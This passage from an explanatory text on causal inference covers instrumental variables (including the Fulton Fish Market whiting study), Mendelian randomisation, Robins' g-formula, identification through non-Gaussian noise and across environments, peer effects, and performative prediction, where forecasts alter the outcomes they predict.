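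The improved scores are evidence that the newer methods better predict the effects of silencing a gene. They are weaker evidence about which genes act on each other directly, because a method also scores well if it draws a direct arrow between two genes when the influence passes through a third. As with glucose and glucagon, finding the direct effect would take a second intervention.

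## What can be learned without an experiment

Researchers cannot set prices in a past market or keep people short of sleep for years to see whether they become depressed. Without an intervention, they need an assumption to rule out rival models that fit the records. Data cannot fully confirm such an assumption, but most have testable consequences.

Simple comparisons between groups tend to fail because people choose which group they join. Imbens (2014), in *Instrumental Variables*, contrasts the choices that economists study with the field trials that statisticians began with, where fertilisers were assigned to plots at random. In A. D. Roy's 1951 economic model, each person chooses hunting or fishing based on which would bring the larger catch. The average catches of hunters and fishers are therefore a poor guide to what a hunter would catch by fishing.

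### Storms at sea

An instrument is an outside signal, supplied by nature or policy, that affects the outcome only through the variable of interest. It serves the same purpose as the coin that moved the thermostat's dial. Angrist and Krueger (2001) explain in *Instrumental Variables and the Search for Identification* that a valid instrument picks out a part of the variable's variation that is unrelated to the omitted causes, and the method uses only that part. In 1928 Philip Wright, who had criticised Moore's line for pig iron, suggested yield per acre as an instrument for estimating the demand for butter and flaxseed, because yields depend mostly on the weather.

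The supply of fresh fish changes daily with the weather. In *The Fulton Fish Market*, Graddy (2006) studied the demand for whiting at New York's main wholesale fish market. Graddy recorded one dealer's prices for four weeks in 1992 and obtained the dealer's inventory sheets for 111 trading days. The price averaged 88 cents a pound, and daily sales averaged 6,335 pounds. A day counted as stormy if, over the three days before it, waves off Long Island averaged more than 4.5 feet and wind speed averaged more than 18 knots. Allowing for the day of the week, the dealer sold about 2,400 pounds less on stormy days than on clear ones, and the price was 32 cents a pound higher.

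The elasticity of demand is the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price rises by 1%. Ordinary regression gives an elasticity of −0.54. The ratio used in the thermostat experiment, with storms as the outside signal, gives −1.08. A 10% price rise would cut sales by about 5% under the first estimate and about 10% under the second. Ordinary regression gives the smaller effect because strong demand raises prices and sales on the same days, which hides part of the fall in sales that higher prices cause.

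That explanation requires sales to respond to the price within the day. *When are Supply and Demand Determined Recursively Rather than Simultaneously?* (Graddy and Kennedy, 2006) explains how they can, even though boats catch the fish the night before. Whiting stays saleable for up to four days, so a dealer can hold fish back when the price is low and sell from stock when it is high. The stock rose or fell by 2,500 pounds on an average day. Similarly, this year's wine price cannot affect the size of the harvest, but that is not enough to rule out a loop if the merchant can choose how much of it to sell.

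If this account is right, ordinary regression should agree with the storm estimate on days when the stock barely changed, because the price then had little influence on the quantity for sale. The table gives the elasticities, with standard errors in brackets.

| Days | Ordinary regression | Storms as instrument |
|---|---|---|
| All 111 | −0.54 (0.18) | −1.08 (0.48) |
| All 111, allowing for day of the week and weather on shore | −0.54 (0.18) | −1.22 (0.53) |
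| 77 days when the stock changed | −0.42 (0.19) | −1.14 (0.43) |
| 34 days when it barely changed | −0.96 (0.45) | −0.97 (3.79) |

Ordinary regression on the 34 days gives −0.96, close to the storm estimates from the whole sample. The storm estimate for those days alone is useless because only about six of them were stormy. Graddy and Kennedy used the demand curve from the 34 days to predict demand on the other days. Predicted demand was above the amount of fish received on 27 of the 37 days when the stock fell, and below it on 35 of the 40 days when the stock rose.

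The evidence is only suggestive. The estimate of −0.96 has a standard error of 0.45, so it is statistically compatible with −0.54. In the full sample, a test of whether the ordinary and storm estimates differ gives a p-value of 0.146, so chance could account for the gap. Selecting days by the change in stock is also risky, because the dealer's decision to hold fish back depends on the price.

#### When a storm is a bad instrument

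Storms would be a bad instrument if they affected demand other than through the price of whiting. Bad weather at sea might come with rain on shore that keeps people out of restaurants. When Graddy controlled for cold and rain on shore, the storm estimate moved only from −1.08 to −1.22. Storms might also leave buyers with older fish, but Graddy found no correlation between storms and the quality of the whiting.

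Another route is harder to rule out, because a storm also keeps boats from catching other fish and so raises the prices of the alternatives to whiting. Buyers then have less reason to switch, and the estimate better describes their response to a general rise in fish prices than to a rise in the price of whiting alone. An investigator could look for this by including the prices of other fish in the analysis, although those prices are also part of feedback loops.

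Comparing several instruments can also reveal that one is invalid, since valid instruments for the same effect should give similar estimates. When Graddy and Kennedy added a second instrument, for days of less severe weather, the estimated elasticity changed from −1.22 to −0.95, a difference well within the margin of error. Similar estimates are weaker evidence of validity when all the instruments share a flaw, as two measures of bad weather might.

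#### What the estimate averages over

Demand differs from day to day, so there is no single elasticity to estimate from the storms. Angrist, Graddy and Imbens (2000) proved in *Non-Parametric Demand Analysis with an Application to the Demand for Fish* that the instrumental estimate is a weighted average of the slopes of the daily demand curves. Days on which a storm would change the price more get more weight, and the average covers only the range of prices that storms produce.

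Suppose a storm raises the price by 5% on half of all days, when the elasticity is −0.5, and by 15% on the other half, when it is −1.5. Sales fall by 2.5% and 22.5%, or 12.5% on average, while the price rises by 10% on average. The ratio of these averages is −1.25, although the average elasticity is −1. Angrist, Graddy and Imbens call such estimates "essentially local and context-specific". The storm estimate is a reasonable guide to the effect of a modest tax on fish but a poor guide to the effect of permanently tripling the price.

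An estimate may also hold only at the scale at which it was measured. Imbens cites an experiment by Bruno Crépon and colleagues, who varied the number of people offered job training in different labour markets and found that the average effect depended heavily on that number. If training helps some people partly by giving them an advantage over others competing for the same jobs, the average benefit will be smaller when everyone is trained.

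Storms identify only the demand curve. Identifying the supply curve would require an instrument that shifts demand without shifting supply, and Graddy and Kennedy did not have one. They add that, with daily data, even a good estimate of supply would combine two responses, fishing more and selling from stock, and would overstate how much extra fish a lasting price rise would bring.

### Instruments for both directions

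In the market model, rainfall shifts supply and income shifts demand, so an investigator who records both can estimate the effect in each direction. *Bidirectional causal inference for binary outcomes in the presence of unmeasured confounding* (2026) extends this to yes-or-no variables such as insomnia and depression, which can cause each other. With a pair of instruments, an investigator can estimate both effects even if an unmeasured variable influences both conditions.

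Biologists often use genetic variants as instruments, a method called Mendelian randomisation, because inheritance is largely random and happens before any illness. They usually search for variants associated with X, use them to estimate X's effect on Y, and then repeat the analysis with X and Y reversed.

In a system with feedback, a search for variants associated with glucose can select the wrong ones. In the glucose and insulin model, glucose (X) affects insulin (Y) by 0.8, and insulin affects glucose by −0.5. A variant that acts directly on glucose changes insulin by 0.8 for every unit of glucose, which is the effect the analyst wants. A variant that acts directly on insulin also changes glucose through the loop, so the search can select it too, but its ratio of insulin change to glucose change is 1/(−0.5) = −2. Mo and Zhao (2026) warn in *Identification and Inference of Bi-directional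 Causal Effects in Mendelian Randomization* that feedback can invalidate instruments in this way in at least one direction.

With many variants, the mistake is detectable because the ratios cluster around 0.8 and −2 instead of a single value. The clusters alone do not show which variants act on which trait, but a biologist may know, for example because one of the genes codes for part of the insulin molecule.

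Sarkar and colleagues proposed a method in 2025 that uses such knowledge. As Ni describes it, the method handles loops with Gaussian noise and hidden common causes, the combination in which the least can be learned from passive records. For every variable, it requires a known instrument that directly affects only that variable. An extension allows instruments that directly affect several variables, provided there are enough instruments and few enough direct effects. With nine instruments and two traits, for example, each trait may respond directly to at most four of the instruments. At least five instruments then affect that trait only through the other one, and they all give the same ratio, so the majority's ratio is the correct one.

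### Treatments that respond to earlier results

Where no instrument exists, an investigator may have a detailed history of each case and assume that it includes everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. For a single treatment, it is then enough to compare treated and untreated cases with the same history and average the differences over the histories. Loops among the background variables need not interfere. *Data-Driven and Cycle-Agnostic Covariate Selection for Nonparametric Causal Effect Estimation* (Garcez Vicente, van Seeventer and Salehkaleybar, 2026) proves that a standard method for choosing which variables to adjust for remains valid despite such loops, as long as the treatment affects nothing but the outcome and the outcome affects none of the other variables. The paper gives the example of cancer patients whose income, habits and health affect one another before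 treatment.

Repeated treatments usually break that condition. For example, a drug changes a blood test result, which then affects the next prescription. Suppose a clinic treats 2,000 patients for a year. Half of them, chosen without regard to their health, take a drug from January to June. Everybody has a blood test in June, and the result is good for 75% of the patients who took the drug and 25% of those who did not. Doctors then prescribe the drug for July to December to 80% of patients with a poor result and 20% of those with a good one. The table covers the patients who took the drug all year and those who never took it.

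| Drug | June test | Patients with this test and the same treatment up to June | Of these, same treatment after June | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All year | good | 750 | 150 | 135 (90%) |
| All year | poor | 250 | 200 | 100 (50%) |
| Never | good | 250 | 200 | 160 (80%) |
| Never | poor | 750 | 150 | 60 (40%) |

The simplest comparison leaves out the test results. Of the 350 patients who took the drug all year, 235 (67%) recovered, compared with 220 (63%) of the 350 who never took it, so the drug appears to add only 4 percentage points. But doctors gave it mainly to patients who were doing badly, so 57% of the patients treated all year had a poor test result, compared with 43% of those never treated.

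Comparing patients with the same test result removes that bias, and the gap is then 10 points for either result. A regression that includes the test would attribute all 10 points to treatment in the second half of the year and none to treatment in the first. This is also wrong, because taking the drug early makes a good test result three times as likely, and holding the result fixed leaves out that benefit. The test result is both a reason for the later treatment and a result of the earlier treatment, like the mouse's approach to the lever in the optogenetics experiments.

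James Robins solved the problem in 1986 with the g-formula. For two periods, it is

P(recovery | do(first, second)) = sum over test results of P(recovery | first, test, second) × P(test | first).

The recovery rates come from patients who followed the whole plan. The frequency of each test result comes from everyone who had the same first treatment, whatever the doctors did next. Treating everybody all year would therefore give a recovery rate of 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80%, and treating nobody would give 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 50%. The drug adds 30 points, seven times the raw gap.

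The formula imitates the do-operator. It keeps the processes that produce the test result and the recovery, and replaces the doctors' decisions with a fixed plan. Weighting gives the same answer. Patients with a good test had a 20% chance of continuing the drug, so each of the 150 who continued counts five times. Patients with a poor test had an 80% chance, so each of the 200 who continued counts 1.25 times. The weighted recoveries are 675 and 125, which add up to 80% of 1,000. Loewinger and colleagues used the same weighting for light flashes, but they knew the probabilities because a computer randomized the flashes, while a clinic has to estimate them from its records.

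Some unrecorded causes do not bias the g-formula. If patients' diets affected both the June test and recovery, the result would still be right as long as diet influenced prescriptions only through the test. The result would be biased if doctors also based prescriptions on signs of health that they did not record. For example, if they withheld the drug from patients with a poor test who looked sturdy, the 150 untreated patients in the bottom row would be healthier than the 750 they represent, and the calculation would understate the drug's benefit.

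Tankpinou Zoumenou and colleagues call the absence of such causes an untestable assumption, but an investigator can still look for warning signs. One check is to apply the same formula to an outcome the drug cannot affect, such as broken bones. A large apparent effect would suggest that treated patients differed in ways the records missed. The formula also works only if some patients with each history received each treatment, which the records do show. If doctors had treated every patient with a poor test, the bottom row would be empty, and filling it would require a further assumption.

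### The shape of the noise

The histories above depend on dates, which some records lack. For a loop observed only at equilibrium, the shape of the noise distribution can still narrow the choice of model. Gaussian noise narrows it least, because any rotation of two independent Gaussian noises of equal variance gives two independent Gaussian noises. Other distributions do not have this property.

Suppose that each noise in the glucose and insulin model takes only two values, with equal probability and the same variance as before. The records then contain only four combinations of X and Y, (0.62, 1.41), (1.27, 0.10), (−0.62, −1.41) and (−1.27, −0.10), which are the corners of a parallelogram. Changing U alone moves the point along a side with slope b = 0.8, and changing V alone moves it along a side with slope 1/a = −2.

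Five different models fitted the earlier records, but only one of them fits these, even though the variances and covariance are the same. The one-way model with an effect of 0.5, for example, gives residuals that are uncorrelated with X but not independent of it. In a correct one-way model, the residual would have the same distribution at every value of X, but here it is 1.10 when X is 0.62 and −0.54 when X is 1.27. Smoother noise blurs the parallelogram, but independent component analysis can still find the two directions if the noises are independent and at most one is Gaussian.

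We cannot tell from the records which noise belongs to which variable. If the sides with slope −2 come from U instead, the effect of X on Y is −2 and the effect of Y on X is 1.25. The records of rainfall and income left the same single alternative, with 1/b in place of a and 1/a in place of b, and it also explains the two clusters of genetic variants. If either effect is zero, there is no alternative, because one of the reciprocals does not exist.

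#### Choosing between the rivals

In a system that adjusts step by step, stability determines which pair of effects is possible, as it did for rainfall and income. The products of the two effects in the example are −0.4 and −2.5, and only the first lies between −1 and 1, as stability requires.

Stability is less helpful when a system adjusts continuously, because a loop of two variables then settles whenever ab is less than 1. If ab is negative, as in the loops that keep a room warm or blood glucose steady, the rival's product, 1/(ab), is also negative, so both loops settle.

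Assuming the wrong stability condition can lead an analyst to the wrong model. The heater model has a product of −8, while its rival, in which heat changes the temperature by −0.25 and the temperature changes the heat by +0.5, has a product of −0.125. An analyst who assumed step-by-step adjustment would reject the heater model, which is the true one, and conclude that heating cools the room.

The rival of a negative loop reverses the sign of both effects, so knowing the sign of one is enough to choose correctly without relying on stability. For example, we know that heaters warm rooms and that insulin lowers glucose.

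Mo and Zhao apply this approach to genetic data. They treat the variants' direct effects on two traits as the independent, non-Gaussian sources, so they don't need to decide in advance which variants are valid instruments. Every variant may affect both traits, as long as its effect on one is unrelated to its effect on the other. In simulations, the bias was negligible and the confidence intervals were generally reliable. To rule out the rival model, Mo and Zhao assume that the product of the traits' effects on each other lies between −1 and 1. If the traits form a strong, gradually adjusting negative loop, that assumption could lead to the wrong model, as it does for the heater, so a biologist should check the signs of the estimates against experimental results.

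#### Several loops and hidden causes

With more variables, only one candidate model is stable if no two loops share a variable, but several may be stable if loops overlap. Jin and colleagues showed in 2025 that instruments can remove this ambiguity. Every loop must pass through at least one variable that has its own known instrument, and loops that share such a variable can share its instrument. Their method needs fewer instruments than Sarkar's, which needs one for every variable, but it also requires non-Gaussian noise and no hidden common causes.

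A hidden common cause moves X and Y together, which adds another direction of variation to the data. *Bayesian Causal Discovery with Cycles and Latent Confounders* (Jin, Lang and colleagues, 2025) separates this effect from the loop's by assuming that hidden causes are Gaussian while the variables' own noises are not. The non-Gaussian part of the data then identifies the loop, provided that loops are stable and do not overlap, and the remainder identifies the hidden causes. This assumption is mathematically convenient, but there is no obvious reason for it to hold in real systems.

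Once investigators have a fitted model, they can test whether its noises are independent. They calculate the noises as X − aY and Y − bX and check whether large values of one tend to accompany large values of the other. If so, there may be a hidden cause, or the relationships may be curved. The test cannot distinguish a model from its rival, because the rival's noises are the same two series with different labels and scales. It also has little power when the noise is nearly Gaussian, and Ni points out that the data may then contain too little information to determine direction at any practical sample size.

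### Changes of unknown origin

Records from several periods or regions can provide causal information that a single set lacks, even if nobody knows what changed between them. In 2015 Dominik Rothenhäusler and colleagues published backShift, a method for linear systems with loops. It assumes that outside disturbances add variation to each variable independently in each period, while the variables' effects on each other stay the same. It allows hidden common causes if their influence also stays the same.

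Suppose that the glucose and insulin model generates records in three periods:

| Period | Var(X) | Var(Y) | Cov(X, Y) | Slope of Y on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 2 | 1.64 | 1.3 | 0.65 |
| C | 1.25 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Between periods A and B, something disturbed glucose more strongly, so Var(U) rose. The covariance grew by 0.8 and the variance of X by 1, which gives b = 0.8. Between A and C, something disturbed insulin, and the covariance fell by 0.5 while the variance of X grew by 0.25, which gives 1/a = −2. A constant hidden common cause would contribute the same amount to every period, so subtracting one period from another would cancel it.

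If both variables receive extra disturbances in every period, no single ratio is enough. Each comparison between periods instead gives one equation,

(1 + ab) × change in Cov(X, Y) = b × change in Var(X) + a × change in Var(Y).

Three periods give two comparisons. If the comparisons differ enough, they narrow a and b to two possible pairs of values, the true pair and the same alternative as before. Choosing between the pairs then requires stability or a known sign.

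A fourth period allows a check, because the same a and b must also satisfy the new equation. They generally will not if the disturbances changed more than the method allows. For example, if the hidden common cause of A and B had strengthened, so that the covariance of U and V rose by a quarter as much as Var(U), the ratio would have been 1.27 instead of 0.8. This error could not have been detected from only three periods. Changes in policy are suspect for the reason Lucas gave, which is that a new policy may change how people behave as well as how often they are disturbed.

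Another method, invariant causal prediction, also compares environments. It looks for predictors whose relationship with the outcome is the same in all of them, and treats these as candidates for direct causes. This works when the noise in the outcome's equation is independent of the outcome's causes. That independence fails in a feedback loop, so the slope in the table changes from 0.5 to 0.65 to 0 although the effect of X on Y is always 0.8. The method would therefore reject X, the only direct cause of Y in the model. An investigator who suspects feedback should not read an unstable slope as evidence of no effect.

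### Influence between friends

Friends tend to behave alike. They may influence each other, which would form a feedback loop, but people also choose friends who resemble them (homophily). In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, Shalizi and Thomas (2010) show that observation generally cannot separate the effects of influence, similarity and personal traits without strong assumptions.

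An example shows why timing does not help. Suppose that half the people in a town are runners, that runners befriend only runners, and that nobody influences anybody. Each month a runner has a 20% chance of buying running shoes, and anyone else has a 2% chance. If your friend bought a pair last month, you are both probably runners. Your chance of buying a pair this month is then 18%, compared with 10% if your friend bought none. Your friend's earlier purchase predicts yours but has no effect on it.

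Shalizi and Thomas give simple counterexamples in which asymmetric prediction between friends does not identify a causal effect. Some researchers had looked for influence in such asymmetries, reasoning that if the behaviour of the people you name as friends predicts yours better than yours predicts theirs, similarity is an unlikely explanation because it works equally in both directions. Copying can also be mistaken for an effect of people's traits. When people merely copy their friends, and friends share lasting traits, those traits become associated with choices to which they have no natural link. For example, a town's left-handers might all end up buying the same brand of tea because they happened to know and copy one another.

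One check is whether a friend's future purchases predict yours as well as past ones do. In the running example they predict equally well, which shows that the friend has no influence, because next month's purchase cannot affect this month's. The check is less clear when influence is mutual, because your purchase may then lead to your friend's.

The alternative is to assume that the recorded histories capture the similarity. In the example, several years of each person's purchases would show who ran, and comparing people with similar records would nearly remove the false effect. Eckles and Bakshy (2017), in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, tested this assumption on the spread of information and media on Facebook. A randomised experiment with 220 million observations gave the true size of the effect, which they then tried to recover from 677 million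 non-experimental observations.

They estimated each person's probability of exposure to a friend's behaviour from that person's record, and used it to make the unexposed group comparable to the exposed one. The results depended on what the record contained:

- With no adjustment, the estimate was 320% too high, or more than four times the true effect.
- Adjusting for demographic and other commonly used variables removed little of this bias.
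- Adjusting for past behaviour closely related to the behaviour under study removed 91%, which leaves an estimate about 29% too high.
- Adjusting for more than 3,700 past behaviours removed over 97%, which leaves an error of less than 10%. The result was statistically indistinguishable from that of the experiment.

This is consistent with Shalizi and Thomas, who allowed that separation is possible if the recorded variables are adequate, as they were in this case. Eckles and Bakshy disclose significant financial interests in Facebook. Their comparison covers one kind of behaviour on one platform, where the company had recorded thousands of past actions for each person. Few investigators have records like these for health or employment.

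An estimate can be badly biased even if it barely moves when the usual background variables are added to a regression, though analysts often find that stability reassuring. Here, adding demographics barely changed the estimate because they had little to do with the source of the bias, and the estimate was still several times too large.

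## When a prediction changes what it predicts

An economist forecasts a glut of wheat and a fall in its price. Growers believe the forecast and plant something else, so the glut never comes and the price holds. A forecast can also help cause the outcome it predicts. If a lender charges more interest to people it expects to fall behind on their payments, the extra cost may make them fall behind. In both cases the forecast is one of the causes of the outcome. When the forecaster uses the outcomes to prepare the next forecast, the forecasts and outcomes form a feedback loop.

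### Two paths to the outcome

Suppose that X measures how heavily a customer is in debt and that the lender's statistical model predicts arrears from X alone. Debt then affects arrears directly, and also through the prediction, which determines the interest rate. With every variable measured from its average,

outcome = gX + c × prediction + noise

prediction = 0.6X.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives a slope of g + 0.6c for the outcome on X. If the slope in the records is 0.9, many pairs of g and c fit equally well. Here are three, with the slope each would produce if the lender switched to a gentler rule, prediction = 0.2X.

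| g | c | Effect of a higher prediction | Slope under the present rule | Slope under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | None | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 1 | More arrears, perhaps through higher interest | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | −0.5 | Fewer arrears, perhaps because staff offer help | 0.9 | 1.1 |

Data on more customers would not narrow the choice. Adding the prediction to the regression would not help either, because the prediction is always exactly 0.6 times X. A thermostat whose dial never moves causes the same kind of failure.

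Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) prove a general version in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*. The target is the average outcome for a person with features x under do(prediction = p). The records do not identify this quantity if the prediction affects the outcome, can take more than one value, and is a fixed function of the features. Each x then appears with only one prediction, so a formula that uses x alone can reproduce the records exactly, but it fails when somebody deploys a different model. For squared error, the extra loss from the change is c² times the average squared difference between the old and new predictions. If X has variance 1, that is 0.16 in the second row of the table and 0.04 in the third.

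Updating the model can be enough to distinguish the three cases. Suppose the lender refits the model to the records and deploys prediction = 0.9X. The slope in the next batch of records would then be 0.9, 1.2 or 0.75, respectively, so the lender could tell which case holds, as long as g and c stayed the same and nothing else changed between batches.

If the lender keeps refitting, this information runs out once the model stops changing. In the third case the slope goes from 0.9 to 0.75 to 0.825 and settles at 0.8. (In the second case it rises by 0.3 each time and never settles.) Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, compare a stable model to an echo chamber, because the data it produces never contradict it. A slope of 0.8 in records made under the rule prediction = 0.8X fits the true values, g = 1.2 and c = −0.5, but it fits g = 0.8 and c = 0 just as well. A lender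 who looked only at the latest records would see an accurate model and no sign that its predictions affected outcomes.

Refitting also carries chance errors into later rounds. In the third case, an estimate that is 0.05 too high in one round lowers the true slope in the next by 0.025. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, found that ordinary confidence regions, which account only for sampling error in the latest round, can miss the stable model far more often than they should. Their correction requires an estimate of how strongly the data respond to the deployed model, which they get by deliberately making small changes to the model.

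### Conditions that restore identification

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe three situations in which one can identify the effect of a prediction from records. All three assume that the prediction influences the outcome but not the features.

#### Random predictions

If the lender adds a random amount to each prediction, customers with the same debts receive different predictions, and regressing the outcome on both X and the prediction recovers g and c. Suppose the random part has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the noise in the outcome has a standard deviation of 1. With 10,000 customers, the standard error of c is about 0.1, which is small enough to distinguish 0, 1 and −0.5. We can use the records to draw conclusions about a new model only where the old model could have made the same predictions for the same people.

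*Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (2013) used this idea to look for feedback in a model running in a search engine. The method adds a little noise to today's predictions and checks whether tomorrow's predictions change with it. Because the noise comes from outside the system, any such change must come from the model's influence, by whatever route.

Lenders cannot simply do the same, because they would have to set interest rates partly at random. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that regulation currently prevents this. Sometimes the data already contain randomness. For example, a student's college results depend on ability, and the college predicts them from a test score that measures ability imperfectly. The error in the score changes the prediction without changing the ability, but using it to estimate the prediction's effect requires knowing how the errors behave.

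#### A model more complicated than the world

The two effects can also be separated when the prediction depends on X in a more complicated way than the direct effect does. Suppose the lender's rule is prediction = 0.6X + 0.2X², while the direct effect of debt on arrears is a straight line. Any curve in the records must then come from the prediction. If the outcome follows 0.9X + 0.2X², the prediction's effect c is 1 and the direct effect g is 0.3.

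The conclusion depends entirely on the direct effect being linear. If debt itself affected arrears by 0.9X + 0.2X², the records would be the same and c would be zero. So we can't assume the condition holds just because machine learning models are often more complicated than the relationships they describe.

#### Predictions that jump

When the prediction is a category, such as "high risk" or "low risk", nearly identical people can fall on opposite sides of the cut-off. If their outcomes differ sharply, the label is the likely reason. This comparison, which economists call a regression discontinuity, assumes that everything else about people changes smoothly at the cut-off.

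For example, some US school districts predict each student's chance of graduating and spend more on those at risk (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*). *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) cites a study of Wisconsin public schools and notes that counsellors often give extra attention to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a fixed threshold.

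A district could estimate the effect of extra attention by comparing students just below the threshold, who receive it, with students just above, who don't. Suppose the threshold is 80% and each group has 1,000 students, close enough to the threshold to be comparable. If 81% of the students who got extra attention graduate, against 78% of the others, the estimated gain is 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 0.5 points to a gain of 6.5. A worthwhile effect can therefore be hard to distinguish from none, even with 2,000 students near the threshold. The estimate also applies only to students near the threshold, so it doesn't show how much the attention would help a student with a 30% chance of graduating, unless the benefit is the same for everyone.

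A warning system can look inaccurate when it succeeds, because the help it prompts changes the outcomes it predicted. Suppose a model correctly predicts that a group of students has a 60% chance of graduating without help, and extra attention then raises the rate to 75%. An auditor who compared forecasts with results would conclude that the model is too pessimistic. If the district refitted the model to these results, the model would start to predict higher graduation rates for similar students, and the district might withdraw the help that produced the increase.

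#### Checking the conditions on simulated effects

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested this on census income records with a simulated effect of the prediction added. They trained models on data produced under one predictor and tested them on data produced under another. When the effect was not identified, including the prediction as an input made forecasts worse than leaving it out. When any one of the conditions held, including it kept forecasts accurate under the new predictor. The simulations cannot show how often real predictions meet these conditions.

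### Testing with random labels

Often the immediate question is whether predictions affect outcomes at all. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose testing this before deploying a model. For each case, the investigator tosses a coin to set the prediction to 0 or 1, treats the case accordingly, and records the yes-or-no outcome. A standard chi-squared test then compares the share of "yes" outcomes in the two groups. Comparing groups formed by a trained model's predictions would not work, because a good model separates cases whose outcomes would differ anyway.

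If the chance of a "yes" is p₀ after one prediction and p₁ after the other, they estimate the number of cases needed in each group as

N = 3.84 × [2(p₀ + p₁) − (p₀ + p₁)²] / [2(p₀ − p₁)²].

This gives 190 cases per group to detect a difference between 50% and 60%, and about 19,200 to detect one between 50% and 51%. These figures are too low for a reliable test because the formula makes the average test statistic equal to the threshold for significance, so an experiment of that size would find the effect only about half the time. An 80% chance of finding it requires roughly twice as many cases.

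Gower-Winter and Krempl used real data from the online fashion shop ZOZOTOWN, which had placed some recommended items on the page at random. They treated an item's position, left or right, as the prediction and a click as the outcome. In the full records, position had a significant effect on clicks for men's items (p = 0.014) but not for women's (p = 0.87). They then drew 1,000 random samples at each sample size and counted how often the test found an effect.

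| Sample size | Men's items | Women's items |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 4.2% |
| 10,000 | 9.4% | 4.2% |
| 100,000 | 52.3% | 1.6% |

Even 100,000 records were enough to detect the effect only about half the time, because it was tiny and clicks were rare. Discarding non-clicks until they were as common as clicks raised the detection rate at 1,000 records from 5% to 23.4%.

The women's column is weak evidence that false alarms are rare. Gower-Winter and Krempl chose those records as the "no effect" case because the same test had found no effect in them, and samples drawn from two groups with nearly equal click rates will seldom differ much. The data show how the test behaves when an effect is small, but the effect is that of a coat's position on a web page rather than of a prediction about a person.

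The test can miss an effect that varies between people. If a "high risk" label helps half of the borrowers and harms the other half equally, the two groups being compared have the same overall result. A negative result could therefore mean that the effects cancelled, though a positive one is still informative. Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge this and add that the test depends on accurate records and outcomes that arrive soon enough to use.

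It also requires random treatment, which can be unacceptable when the label decides who gets a loan or a curative therapy. An older method, which George Adam and colleagues described in 2020, avoids this by tracking changes in the share of true cases that a deployed model catches. In Gower-Winter and Krempl's comparison, the older method was less consistent and needed far more data, although they had to rebuild it from a written description. If only mistaken predictions change outcomes, it is also least sensitive when the model is accurate.

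### Before and after publication

Without a coin toss, an investigator might compare a theory's record before and after people learned of it. The philosopher Yotam Harel builds a definition on this comparison. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, calls a theory self-defeating for a particular quantity and group of people if four conditions hold:

- The theory's earlier prediction was true and its later one false.
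- At the later time, the people believed the prediction.
- Their belief explains their reaction.
- Their reaction was enough to make the prediction false.

A self-fulfilling theory's earlier prediction is false and its later one is true. The wheat forecast, which Harel takes from a 1963 paper by R. C. Buck, is self-defeating if the economist's theory predicted prices correctly until the growers read it.

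Buck's own definition asked whether the prediction would have had a different result if it had stayed private. Harel objects that we can't observe what would have happened, but we can check the records to see whether earlier predictions were right. This check is useful because if the theory was already failing before the growers heard of it, there is less reason to blame them for its latest failure.

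Even with this comparison, an investigator still needs a counterfactual, because a drought in the year of publication could also make a reliable theory unreliable. To show that the growers' reaction was enough to falsify the forecast, the investigator has to estimate what the price would have been if the growers had planted as usual, which Buck's definition already required.

Harel's example of the snow leopard has the same difficulty. Several scientists had expected the species to go extinct soon, governments and conservation groups acted, and in 2017 the International Union for Conservation of Nature declared that it was no longer endangered. Harel treats this as a clear case of a self-defeating prediction, and as evidence that the phenomenon extends beyond the social sciences. The order of events fits that account, but establishing it would also require an estimate of how many animals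 would have survived without protection, and evidence that the forecasts prompted the protection.

### Forecasts that come true

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that reliable economic forecasts were impossible because publishing one changes the economy. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied in 1954 that a forecaster can allow for the reaction. Suppose a road has a 90% chance of being jammed if the forecaster announces a 0% risk, and each percentage point added to the announced risk keeps enough drivers away to cut the chance by 0.6 points. If the forecaster announced 90%, the chance would fall to 36%. A forecast of 56.25% would be accurate, because 90 − 0.6 × 56.25 = 56.25.

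Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain why, whenever the outcome responds continuously to the forecast, some forecast equals the outcome it produces. On a plot of outcome against forecast, both between 0 and 1, the curve runs unbroken from the left edge of the square to the right edge, so it must touch the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal.

Harel denies that reactions are usually so smooth. Votes come in whole numbers, newspapers round their polls, and shoppers may treat $40 very differently from $39.99. A response that jumps can skip over the diagonal. Some reactions are also too inventive to predict, such as a new technology that someone develops because of a forecast. Sometimes people want the forecast to fail. Harel suggests that firms under price controls may create shortages to discredit the official who set the price, though firms would hide this and it would be hard to prove.

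Perdomo shows that jumps are less of an obstacle if the forecaster can randomise. Suppose an event's probability is always one percentage point above the forecast when the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. No single forecast can be right. But if the forecaster tosses a coin each time to choose between announcing 50% and slightly more than 50%, the event happens about half the time, which matches the average forecast.

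The general method adjusts each new forecasting rule so that past errors tend to cancel, then makes each later forecast with a rule picked at random from those already used. After n rounds, the remaining error is roughly proportional to 1/√n. The proof holds for almost any response, even if people always do the opposite of the forecast, as long as they respond to a given forecast the same way every time.

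This meets a weaker standard than Harel's. Perdomo's forecasts are calibrated, meaning that events given a 50% chance happen about half the time. Harel's standard requires a particular public prediction to be true, which is still impossible when the response jumps over the diagonal.

Calibration also doesn't show whether the forecast influenced the event. In Perdomo's example, the event follows the announcement almost exactly, yet the calibrated forecaster's records look like those of someone predicting a fair coin, because both consist of forecasts near 50% and an event that happens half the time.

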